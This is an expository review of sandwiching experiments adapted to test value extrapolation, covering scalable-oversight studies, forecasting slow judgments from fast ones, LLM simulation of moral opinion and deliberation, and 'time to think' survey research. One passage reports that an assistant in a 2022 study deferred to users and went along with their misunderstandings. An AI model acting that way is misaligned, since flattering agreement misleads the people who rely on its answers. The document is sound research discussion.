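# Sandwiching experiments with tiers of reflection as tests of value extrapolation

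## How sandwiching is adapted from expertise to reflection

Value extrapolation means inferring what a person or group would want, or would judge to be right, if they knew more and had reflected more. It comes up in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, because people's immediate answers often differ from what they would say later. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) treats human values as whatever drives people's choices, "suitably corrected by reflection".

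The best-known form of value extrapolation is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a future AI system of overwhelming power. The system would act on the wishes people would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", chiefly where those wishes converge. In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters he wants box B. In another example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week of thought. The proposal also includes much larger extrapolations, such as to the opinions a person would hold after a year of thinking or fifty years of growing up.

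Nobody can check the output of such a procedure directly, because the Fred who has thought for fifty years longer does not exist. The obvious substitute is to show the result to people alive now. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no, but he is uneasy about giving the past a veto over the future. Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by much of the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who has reflected less may reject an answer because it is mistaken or because he has not reflected enough to accept it, and we cannot tell which from his reaction alone.

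Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by how far they are from the person's present view. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the answer. At medium distance, agreement would take long education and argument, and at long distance the person would find the answer incomprehensible. Experiments can reach the near end of this range, because a volunteer can spend a week, though not fifty years, reading and discussing before she says what she thinks. People who have thought about the same questions for only a few minutes can then try to reach her answers with a model's help. This is a sandwiching experiment with tiers of reflection, where a tier is a group of people, or a stage for one person, defined by how much time, information and discussion went into an answer. Several published studies have run parts of this design, but none appears to have run all of it.

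### The original proposal and its first test

Sandwiching began as a way to test methods for overseeing AI models. Developers train these models partly on human judgments of their output, which works less well as the models surpass their judges. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that would still work at that point. Such methods are hard to test because once a system is better than every human at a task, no human can confirm that the oversight succeeded.

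In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) suggested that researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for a way to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In one of her examples, researchers first train a model to translate between English and French using feedback from people fluent in both languages. They then try to match that performance using only people who are fluent in one language and have at most a dictionary for the other. The tools these people use must not draw on the bilinguals' knowledge, or success would be no evidence that the method works without bilinguals. Cotra hoped that a technique that worked on several tasks, and for people at several levels of ability, would keep working after models had surpassed the best experts. The definition has changed little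 since then. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also defines sandwiching as a weaker group using a model to perform as well as a stronger one.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, and defined roles for three parties. The non-expert participants understand the task and try honestly, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge and skill but does not use it reliably. The expert evaluators have all of it, and take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

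Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of them too specialised for a layperson. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five. The team recruited five people for each set and used 100 questions in each human condition. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, weak by present standards. Participants answered some questions alone and others while questioning the assistant freely. The team also tested the model by itself with three styles of prompt.

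| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, after five solved examples | 61.9% | not run |
| Model alone, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points above the model's best result on both question sets, but well below the experts. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged how far they had relaxed the original design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key stood in for the experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which would not be possible for people overseeing a superhuman system. The team excluded the best participant from each set because sandwiching requires people who lack something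 the model can supply. One of them scored 84% on MMLU unaided, compared with 57% for the rest. Even when the participants' pooled MMLU answer carried the maximum possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

Later work has cast some doubt on the gain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found that on MMLU, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that some of the improvement came from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. In their own experiment, they asked 192 people questions on topics few of them would know well, namely law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.71 after conversation with a model, but the model's own first answers scored 0.75, so participants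 would have done better on average by always accepting those answers.

### Reflection in place of expertise

The QuALITY half of the 2022 experiment already comes close to a test of reflection. The standard there was the performance of readers without a time limit, so the bottom and top of the sandwich differed mainly in how much time they had with the text. To adapt this to value extrapolation, experimenters would keep the difference in time but ask participants what is right or worth wanting instead of what happened in a story.

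People who answer without help after seconds or minutes replace the non-experts and form the brief tier. People who answer after the longest reflection in the study replace the experts and form the top tier. People in the assisted tier reflect as briefly as those in the brief tier but have a model to help them. The assistance has to close the gap between the brief and top tiers, measured as the average distance between their answers to the same questions.

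The model stands between the two human tiers only if it can predict the top tier's answers better than brief reflectors can. General knowledge does not guarantee this. A model might have absorbed the whole medical and legal literature on assisted dying and still be no better than a layperson at predicting where people end up after a weekend of discussing it. Researchers can test this by asking both the model and the brief reflectors to forecast the top tier's answers, and comparing the errors. If the brief reflectors forecast as well as the model, the model does not stand above them, however well informed it is. The setup also fails if the model's forecasts match the top tier as closely as a second group of long reflectors would. No tier is then above the model, and the experiment runs into the difficulty that sandwiching was meant to avoid.

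As in the original design, a model can have the relevant ability without using it. Participants in 2022 noticed that the assistant sometimes deferred to them too much and went along with their misunderstandings, which leads to a wrong answer on an exam question. When the question is about values, a model that goes along with the user's first reaction only repeats her brief answer, even when the same model, if asked for a forecast, would correctly predict that she would change her mind.

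The two excluded participants have a counterpart in reflection studies. Someone who nursed a dying parent may have thought about assisted dying for years, and her ten-second answer may be as considered as any in the top tier. The brief tier limits only the time people spend during the study. Researchers who want a real gap between tiers therefore have to ask participants about earlier reflection or choose questions that few people have considered before.

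Recchia and colleagues were troubled by participants answering from their own knowledge. On exam questions, participants will know fewer things that the model doesn't as models improve, so a method that depends on such knowledge will not work for long. A person's information about what she cares about is harder to replace, since a model has much of it only if she supplies it. When the target is her own later judgment, answering from her own knowledge is a legitimate part of the method.

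### Helping people answer and predicting what they will answer

Two experiments fit this description. In the assistance version, brief reflectors talk to the model and then give their own answers, which the researchers compare with the top tier's. In the prediction version, the model takes the brief reflectors' unaided answers, perhaps with some information about the people who gave them, and estimates what those people would say after longer reflection.

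Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, built a version based on prediction three years before Cotra's proposal. Each participant gave a fast, a medium and a slow judgment on the same question, and the algorithm had to predict individuals' slow judgments that the researchers had held back, whether or not those judgments were correct. Coherent extrapolated volition also relies on prediction, on a vastly larger scale. Yudkowsky imagined a detailed model of each mind, and thought that a system that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would harm them, because people ought to work out their own philosophies.

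Success in one version does not imply success in the other. Suppose people usually become more lenient the longer they discuss criminal sentences. A model could use that pattern to predict their later answers quite well without having any argument that would persuade a particular person. The assistance version is more demanding in this respect, because the person has to end up holding the answer herself. It is directly relevant to what Yudkowsky calls short distance, where people agree once they have heard the explanation. But it can also go wrong in an additional way, because a persuasive model can shift people's answers with bad arguments as well as good ones.

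The form of the help also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people corrected their judgments when they followed a debate over the answer. In a comparison condition, where a single expert argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.25% before and 48.75% after). These questions had right answers, but designers of a value experiment also have to choose between one adviser and several opposed ones, and they have less to check their results against if the adviser misleads people.

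For the same reason, a study of assistance is hard to interpret without the prediction version. Bowman and colleagues could say that conversation added something only because they had also tested the model alone. Recchia and colleagues used the same comparison to find that their participants did worse than the model alone. If assisted people's answers are further from the top tier's than the model's own forecasts are, the model had useful information that people didn't get from the conversation or had their own reasons to reject.

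### Three differences from the original design

Questions of value have no independent answer key. Bowman and colleagues could leave the experts out because their questions came with correct answers. Evans and colleagues also chose tasks with known answers, estimating quantities and checking political claims, although they noted that slow judgments need not be about objective facts. They also noted that the professional fact-checkers' verdicts they used as truth were themselves especially slow expert judgments.

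*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of values, because it measures success by what the user wants. Its system takes a non-expert who wants a website through a long series of small choices and turns them into a specification. When GPT-5 wrote the specification, the share of the user's requirements it met rose from 0.503 after ordinary conversation to 0.670. But the researchers had fixed each user's intent beforehand in a document based on a real website, and in the main experiment a second model played the user with access to that document. A person who has not yet thought about a question has no such fixed answer, because her later view forms partly through reflection. A prediction of that view can therefore only be compared with what she, or someone like her, says after reflecting.

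One person can occupy both tiers when they differ in reflection rather than expertise. A layperson cannot become bilingual during a study, but someone can answer a question on Monday, read about and discuss it, and answer again on Sunday. Differences between her two answers then cannot come from differences between people, and researchers can study her values in particular, whereas separate groups would give them only averages. However, people remember their first answers and may stick to them to be consistent. The same person also cannot serve in the assisted tier and then in an independent top tier on the same question, because the model's help would influence her later thinking. A study of assistance therefore needs different people in the top tier or different questions.

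The top tier could also be given a model's help. Cotra raised this possibility for expertise. Once models beat the best stock-pickers, researchers could compare assisted analysts with assisted laypeople. In reflection experiments, people who deliberate for a week would now naturally use a model. But if the same model advises both tiers, they may agree because it influenced both in the same way.

The top tier may also differ from the bottom without being better. In the original design, experts are the top tier because they get more answers right than non-experts, 90% against 57% on MMLU. With values, the experiment records only that people changed their answers, which they may have done because they learned something, were tired, or were persuaded by a confident speaker. Irving and Askell consider defining alignment by the answer a person would give with her biases pointed out, all the world's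 knowledge available and unlimited time to think, but say it is unclear whether this is well defined for actual humans. A sandwiching experiment can measure agreement with longer reflection, but whether longer reflection should be the standard needs a separate argument.

### The share of the gap recovered

The natural measure of success is how much of the gap the assistance closes. Let B stand for the brief tier's answers, A for the assisted tier's, L for the top tier's, and L′ for those of a second top-tier group that reflected for just as long under the same conditions. Let d be the average distance between two sets of answers to the same questions, for instance in points on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The share of the gap recovered is then

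R = (d(B,L) − d(A,L)) / (d(B,L) − d(L,L′))

The numerator is the distance that assistance removed, and the denominator is the distance it could reasonably have removed. Two groups of long reflectors will not give identical answers, because they contain different people who had different discussions. It would be unfair to expect assisted people to agree with one group more closely than the other group does, so the distance between the two groups, d(L,L′), is used as the noise ceiling.

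Suppose that the brief tier's answers differ from the top tier's by 14 points on average, the assisted tier's differ by 10, and the two top-tier groups differ from each other by 6. Assistance removed 4 of a possible 8 points, so R is 50%. A researcher who ignored the noise ceiling would divide 4 by 14 and report 29%. By that calculation, even a method that made brief reflectors answer like long ones would score only 57%.

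The figures from 2022 fit the same formula if d is the error rate against the answer key and the experts' error rate is the ceiling. People with the model recovered 55% of the gap between unassisted people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. At its best, the model alone recovered 26% and 41%.

R is zero when assistance makes no difference and negative when it moves people away from the top tier. If the assisted answers in the example had ended up 16 points away, R would be −25%. R can also exceed 100% in the prediction version, where the model's forecasts replace A. L′ includes the random variation of a second group of people, but a forecast need not, so a very good forecast could be closer to L than L′ is.

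When one person occupies both tiers, L′ comes from a retest in which she reflects again for the same length of time and gives new answers. With separate groups, L′ should be about as large as the brief and assisted groups, because small samples differ more by chance. In both cases, d(L,L′) roughly measures what Yudkowsky calls spread, which is how much an extrapolation's outcome varies through chance or unpredictable factors. If the spread is nearly as large as the gap, R becomes useless. For example, with a gap of 7 points and a ceiling of 6, a single point of movement takes R from 0 to 100%.

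## Prediction studies: forecasting slow judgments from fast ones

In a 2018 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants' fast and slow answers differed less than the team had hoped. The experiment is still the closest early attempt at the prediction version of the design, and a study of values could easily repeat its mistakes.

If checking the claims in a lecture takes five hours, nobody can collect millions of such checks to train an algorithm, but a viewer can give an impression after 30 seconds. So Evans and colleagues hoped that many fast judgments and a few slow ones would let them forecast the slow judgments that nobody had time to make. The research organisation Ought ran the study with Oxford researchers, and its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, also describes the work as a simplified test for AI alignment, which may need fast systems that reproduce judgments people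 reach only with time and help.

### Two tasks and three time limits

In the Fermi task, participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. They used rough estimates and mental arithmetic and could not look anything up. In the political task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The statements and the official verdicts came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In both tasks, participants answered with a probability that the statement was true.

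For each Fermi question, participants had 15 seconds to make a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 seconds for the slow one. In the political task, the limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Slow judgments came after about four minutes of thought in the Fermi task and eight in the political task, and often sooner, because participants could stop early.

The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments, a third of them slow, from 619 people on 2,379 questions. The political data contained 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 statements. The median participant answered five questions in each task. Most were volunteers from social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The team had tried paid crowdworkers first, but found no payment scheme that rewarded effort without also rewarding people for looking up the answers.

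The researchers scored each algorithm's forecasts of the slow judgments by their mean squared error,

(1/|T|) Σ (h − ĥ)²

where T is the set of cases held back for testing, h is the person's slow judgment and ĥ is the forecast. If someone settled on 0.9 and the algorithm forecast 0.6, that case added 0.09 to the sum.

To test how few slow judgments an algorithm needed, the researchers hid ("masked") many of them during training. Light masking removed the slow judgment from 90% of cases and heavy masking from 97%, and most of those cases lost the medium judgment too. For each test case, they also removed the medium judgment of the person whose slow judgment was being forecast and, four times out of five, her fast one. So the algorithms usually had to forecast someone's slow answer without seeing her fast answer to the same question, although a study of value extrapolation would normally start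 from that answer.

### Modest gains over guessing

| Forecasting method | Fermi, all data | Fermi, heavy masking | Political, all data | Political, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network for people and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Nearest neighbours (similar people) | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorisation (hidden traits of people and questions) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
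| Bayesian regression on all answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| True answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| True answer plus base rates | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The best method on the full data was one of the simplest. It pooled everyone's judgments on a question and fitted their trend over time, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering. Always answering 50% gave a root-mean-square error of 37 percentage points on both Fermi questions and political statements. The method reduced this to 31 points on Fermi questions, but only to 35 on political statements.

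When masking left slow judgments for only 3% of the training cases, the best method in each task still kept roughly two-thirds of its advantage over always answering 50%. This is encouraging for value studies, where a slow judgment may take a weekend.

The last two rows of the table show forecasters that had the answer key. The first predicted that everyone would give the right answer with full certainty, and did far worse than always saying 50%, since people hedge and make mistakes. The second predicted the average probability people give to true statements when a statement was true, and the average they give to false statements when it was false. On Fermi questions, the best method without the answer key beat the second forecaster, so other people's answers predicted someone's slow judgment better than the truth did. In the political task the truth was more useful, and Evans and colleagues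 thought that a language model able to work out the answers could improve the forecasts. To predict judgments about values, a forecaster has to rely on information about people instead.

The comparison lacks the most important baseline for value extrapolation, a forecast that each person's slow judgment will equal her fast one. Participants also didn't answer the same question twice under the same conditions, so there is no noise ceiling. We would need both the baseline and the ceiling to work out how much of the gap between fast and slow answers any algorithm closed, so the published errors are not enough.

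### Why the data disappointed

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset was a poor testing ground. Slow judgments were only slightly more accurate than fast ones. Many people started near 50% and became more confident in either direction, while those who started out confident seldom changed their estimates. The team recommended tasks that need more thought and research, and in which each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly, because people stop trying when effort doesn't seem to help. Moral questions may be different. Someone can feel certain about assisted dying within seconds without having considered it, and her certainty may be a worse sign that her judgment will last than certainty about a factual question, such as the weight of a whale.

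The algorithms also could not detect differences between participants. When the researchers ranked participants by accuracy on half of the data and checked them on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were equally good. The answers carried little information because many questions drew only near-certain or near-ignorant responses. More questions per person, practice rounds and clearer wording would help, as would richer answers, such as a rating on a scale or a written review. A study of values with only five answers from each participant may show how far people's judgments move on average, but it will show little about which people change theirs.

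Finally, with fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the algorithms could not learn from the text which questions people would find hard. A method that ignores the text has no information about a question no one has answered yet. Evans and colleagues suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast answers, or choosing a task where a pre-trained language model would help.

The method can also be applied to subjective questions, and the team thought these might help because people differ more visibly in their interests than in their skill at estimation. In a third task, they asked researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers answered. Ought has since closed the web app that collected the judgments, but the data and models are still public in a code repository, also called *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

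### Language models as predictors of present opinion

Current language models remove the last of these obstacles, because they can answer a question that no participant has seen. They are also good at estimating average moral opinion. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The models' ratings correlated with the average ratings from 727 Americans at between .93 (GPT-3.5) and .97 (GPT-5). Half of the scenarios were newly written and so probably not in the training data, and on those the correlations were still .89 to .95.

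Larger models appear to match human moral preferences more closely. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this trend across 75 model configurations on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The distance from human preferences was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about a fifth closer.

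Correlations make the models look more accurate than they are, however. A sandwiching experiment measures how far apart judgments are, and a model can rank scenarios almost perfectly while exaggerating how good or bad they are. GPT-5's root mean squared error was a full point on the nine-point scale, whereas two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.23 points on average. Forecasts for individuals were much worse. Dillion and colleagues gave a Llama model the demographic details of 16,000 people in 32 countries and had it answer questions about family values as each of them. Its answers correlated with theirs at only .28.

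A model's estimate of how much people disagree depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. Putting the same question to a model hundreds of times produces answers that vary far less than people's do. Dillion and colleagues got better results by asking directly what share of people would choose each answer, or how large the standard deviation would be. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real ones at .53. This is useful for value extrapolation because a forecast for a group should include how much its members will still disagree after reflection.

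Models' stated confidence is a poor guide to their errors, though. GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings was practically unrelated to their distance from the human average (a correlation of −.02), and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when its errors were larger. When GPT-5 predicted the whole distribution of human answers instead, higher confidence went with smaller errors. Ought had wanted forecasters that would recognise unfamiliar cases and act cautiously in them. That ability matters more the further one extrapolates, because there are fewer human answers to check against.

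Language models can also miss a change in meaning when only a few words change. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, altered a few words in 30 moral scenarios so that the meaning changed considerably. People rated campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 on average, and at −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81. Over all 30 scenarios, the human averages shifted by 2.20 points and the model's by 0.42, and the correlation between the model's ratings and people's fell from .99 to .53.

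Dillion and colleagues think the test was partly to blame. In one altered scenario, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People found the altered set more confusing than the originals and disagreed about it more. After allowing for both, the models' extra error on that set was no longer statistically significant, although 30 scenarios are too few to rule out a real difference. The researchers also wrote their own, clearer versions, and the models did about as well on those as on the originals. Confusing scenarios explain some of the failure, but the sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners is not confusing. Value experiments should include such pairs of original and altered scenarios, because a model that matches people's judgments by relying on familiar wording will miss the details that reflection tends to bring out.

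### Forecasting a change of mind

All these results concern what people say now. Value extrapolation requires predicting what they would say later, and a model that does the first well may not do the second well. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that how well models agree with people on basic dilemmas is partly separate from how well they track the way people's choices shift with the circumstances. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared models' estimates with four waves of the World Values Survey and found that the models captured differences between countries better than changes within them. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) lists simulating studies that follow people over time as an unsolved problem.

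The most direct evidence comes from deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after balanced briefings, small-group discussion and questions to experts. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 American voters. Five models were given the participants' demographic profiles and answered in character, before and after reading balanced briefing material. The clearest results come from five questions about the opposing party, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column below shows each forecast minus the human change.

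| Forecast | Change in hostility to the other party | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual participants | −0.21 | – |
| No change | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

A prediction that nobody would change would have been more accurate than all five models. GPT-5.1 wrongly predicted that people would become more hostile, although it got the direction of change right on most policy questions. As a control, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. With both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, the simulated people then became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change that real deliberation produced. Much of the simulated change evidently has nothing to do with the reasons in the briefings. The comparison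 with real deliberation is somewhat unfair to the models, because the real participants also talked to each other and heard experts, while the simulated ones only read.

The problem persists in newer models. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested six of them, including two from the GPT-6 family, on a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 simulated citizens from real participants' records. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the materials and 59.2% after three days of deliberation, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about two points. Initial support among the simulated citizens ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, and all six groups ended with a majority against resuming.

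That poll is an awkward test because its overall percentages could stay level while many individuals changed sides in opposite directions, and the organisers did not release individual answers from the later waves. In another condition, which resembles value extrapolation more closely, Jang and colleagues told the simulated citizens what their real counterparts had first answered. The final percentages then came closer to the real ones, mostly because the models kept the side they were given, which amounts to predicting no change.

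Individual data are available from shorter conversations. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after discussing a practical problem with an AI assistant. Four models then forecast the second rating from the first one and the full transcript. Forecast and actual changes correlated at .38 to .46, so the forecasts had some predictive value. But the best model, GPT-4o, had a typical error of 20 points, and the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average change for everyone would have done almost as well. Adding people's demographics and personality scores brought no consistent improvement. The models could also read the conversation that changed the person's mind, whereas in value extrapolation that conversation has not taken place.

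Part of the remaining error is noise that no forecaster could remove. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), when people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, their answers crossed the midpoint of the scale in 8.1% of cases. With one of the models, the answers of ordinary simulated respondents crossed it in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, though nothing had happened between the two answers. Anyone who simulates reflection therefore also needs to run the simulation without it, and count only the difference between the two runs as a change of mind.

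Some of these failures may come from how researchers posed the question. Earlier work found that people who must wait 15 seconds before judging whether someone broke a rule give more weight to the rule's literal text, and less to its purpose, than people who must answer within four seconds. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) told language models about the same time limits. GPT-4o and a Llama model did not change their answers, and two other models reproduced only part of the human pattern. But telling a model about a time limit does not change how long it computes, and Nunes and colleagues consider it reasonable for a model to ignore the limit. To test whether a model can forecast how thinking time affects people's judgments, researchers have to ask it how people would judge under each time limit.

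Some evidence suggests that better methods would help. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that language models with plain instructions fail to reproduce how beliefs change during a conversation. They scored 64 for human likeness, while a model that updates its beliefs by explicit probability rules scored 81, close to the human reference of 80. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. Deliberation can be treated as such an experiment, with a briefing and discussion as the intervention.

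Two studies, one by Wali and Tayyab and the other by Jang and colleagues, had models play individual citizens, although Dillion and colleagues found that asking for a whole distribution of opinion works better than role-play. A fairer test would ask a model directly for the average and spread of a panel's answers after deliberation, and compare its error with that of predicting no change. The test would have to use polls whose results are not yet public, because all six models in the Korean study could name the panel's final recommendation when asked.

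## Randomised time to think: what people say they would pay

In a 1992 study, Dale Whittington and colleagues asked households in Anambra State, Nigeria, what they would pay for public water taps and for private connections. Half of the respondents answered during the interviewer's first visit, while the other half heard the same description but had a night to think before answering. The overnight group offered about 37% less for public taps and 32% less for private connections.

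Economists use this kind of survey, called contingent valuation, to put a price on things people cannot yet buy, such as cleaner air or a new vaccine. Critics object that people name higher sums than they would pay, so some researchers give respondents a night to think, hoping for more cautious answers. Immediate answers then form the brief tier of reflection and overnight answers the top tier, though no model helps respondents in either.

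### Four vaccine surveys

*Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) provides the largest body of evidence. It combined surveys about new cholera and typhoid vaccines in Kolkata, India (559 people), Matlab, Bangladesh (591), Beira, Mozambique (991) and Hue, Vietnam (400). In Kolkata, interviewers described a vaccine, reminded people that they had other things to spend money on, and asked whether they would buy it at a randomly chosen price. People in the overnight group kept a card listing points to consider, such as their income and their risk of disease. The interviewer encouraged them to discuss the decision at home and told them the price the next day. The percentages who said they would buy the vaccine for themselves were as follows.

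| Price | Cholera, immediate | Cholera, overnight | Typhoid, immediate | Typhoid, overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.22 | 89% | 82% | 91% | 88% |
| $0.56 | 68% | 60% | 86% | 69% |
| $1.11 | 63% | 49% | 63% | 52% |
| $11.10 | 18% | 18% | 20% | 9% |

Averaged over all the estimates from the four sites, people in the overnight groups would pay 41% less for their own vaccine and 28% less to vaccinate their households. The estimated falls for people's own vaccines ranged from 12% to 105%. The 105% figure came from a statistical model that put the overnight group's value slightly below zero, and without it the average fall was 36%. Many of the individual differences were not statistically significant, but nearly all were decreases.

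Overnight respondents were also more confident in some of the surveys. In Kolkata, 86% of them were very certain of their answer about the cholera vaccine, compared with 68% of those who answered at once, but there was no such difference for the typhoid vaccine. Demand was still lower among overnight respondents when Cook and colleagues excluded everyone who was unsure, which suggests that the delay did more than remove careless answers.

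The extra reflection was modest, with a median reported thinking time of 20 minutes and an average of 37. Across the four sites, 69% of respondents consulted someone in their household and 23% consulted someone outside it. In the overnight groups, people who thought for longer did not give systematically lower answers, but they chose how long to think, so this is little evidence of what more time would have done.

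The comparison between groups was also less clean than in a textbook randomised trial. In Kolkata and Hue, interviewers finished the immediate group before starting the overnight group, so that neighbours could not warn each other about the questions. In Hue the groups differed, as 26% of the immediate group had been to university but only 11% of the overnight group, whose incomes were also lower. Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*, found that the overnight group there would pay about half as much, and that richer and better-educated people generally offered more. Some of the fall in Hue may therefore reflect who was in each group. This is less of a worry elsewhere, because the groups in Kolkata and Matlab were more alike and the effect remained after adjustment for people's characteristics.

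### Where the effect was small or absent

According to a report by the UNDP-World Bank Water and Sanitation Program, an extra day to think made almost no difference to what people in Kumasi, Ghana, offered to pay for improved latrines or for flush toilets connected to a sewer. It lowered offers only among people who already had a flush toilet and were asked about a sewer connection, and only in some statistical models. The report suggests that the longer people thought about sewers, the less the interviewer's description impressed them. The test was narrow, covering only tenants with a private water connection. Still, latrines are familiar in Kumasi and people already paid to use them, so they may have had less to work out overnight.

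A later survey in Douala, Cameroon, found a smaller fall in willingness to pay than the vaccine studies did. *The economic value of improved air quality in urban Africa* (Donfouet, Cook and Jeanty, 2014) reports that 496 heads of household were asked to vote on a one-time addition to their electricity bill to fund cleaner air, which would reduce breathing-related illness by a quarter. Those given a night to think were willing to pay 13%, 16% or 24% less on average, depending on the estimation method.

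The Douala team also invited the people who had answered at once to reconsider. Only three of 169 changed their vote, all from no to yes. In Hue, by contrast, enough of the immediate group lowered their answers for the difference from the overnight group to disappear. Donfouet and colleagues suspect that their respondents in Douala were anchored to their first answers or felt that they had already finished the task. This matters for any experiment that puts the same person in both tiers. Had the Douala team relied on people revising their own answers, they would have missed the evidence, from the comparison between groups, that reflection lowers those answers.

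### Seven explanations

The overnight answers could differ for reasons that have little to do with reflection. Cook and colleagues list seven possible mechanisms, several of which may operate at once.

Three of them are reflection in the ordinary sense. An interviewer who spends half an hour describing a vaccine makes it seem unusually important, and by the next morning the respondent may have remembered other expenses, such as school fees. She may also have had too little time or attention during the interview to weigh every feature of the offer. If she has never considered buying one before, she may need time to work out what she wants.

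There is some evidence for each. In Hue, the overnight group's choices depended more strongly on price. This could be because people were considering their budgets, or because their choices were less erratic. Fewer of them contradicted themselves (14 of 200, against 22 of 200 in the immediate group), for example by choosing a vaccine over nothing on one card and nothing over the same vaccine on another. In a Philippine sanitation survey that Cook and colleagues review, people who answered at once offered more if the interviewer opened with a higher price, and a night to think removed that influence. Svedsater (2007), in *Ambivalent statements in contingent valuation studies*, gave some of his 111 London students a week to consider donating to an environmental programme, and they became less willing to pay and less uncertain.

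Respondents may say yes to please an interviewer in their living room and find it easier to say no after a night alone. This would change what they are willing to say without changing their values. The Douala survey tested for this with a third group, who answered at once but sealed their votes in an envelope. If politeness had inflated the spoken answers, the secret votes should have been lower. They were 74% higher on one estimate, and about equal when the researchers counted only votes that people were definitely sure of. Politeness therefore seems unlikely to explain the overnight fall in Douala, though interviewers elsewhere may have had more influence.

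Family bargaining is harder to classify. A husband may help his wife reflect by reminding her of an unpaid bill, or he may overrule her. The surveys recorded that couples talked but not what they said. Bargaining probably doesn't account for the fall, though, because it was usually at least as large among overnight respondents who had consulted nobody, and people who had discussed the vaccine tended to want it slightly more. A couple's joint answer may better predict what a household buys, but an experiment on one person's values would need to separate that person's answer from the couple's.

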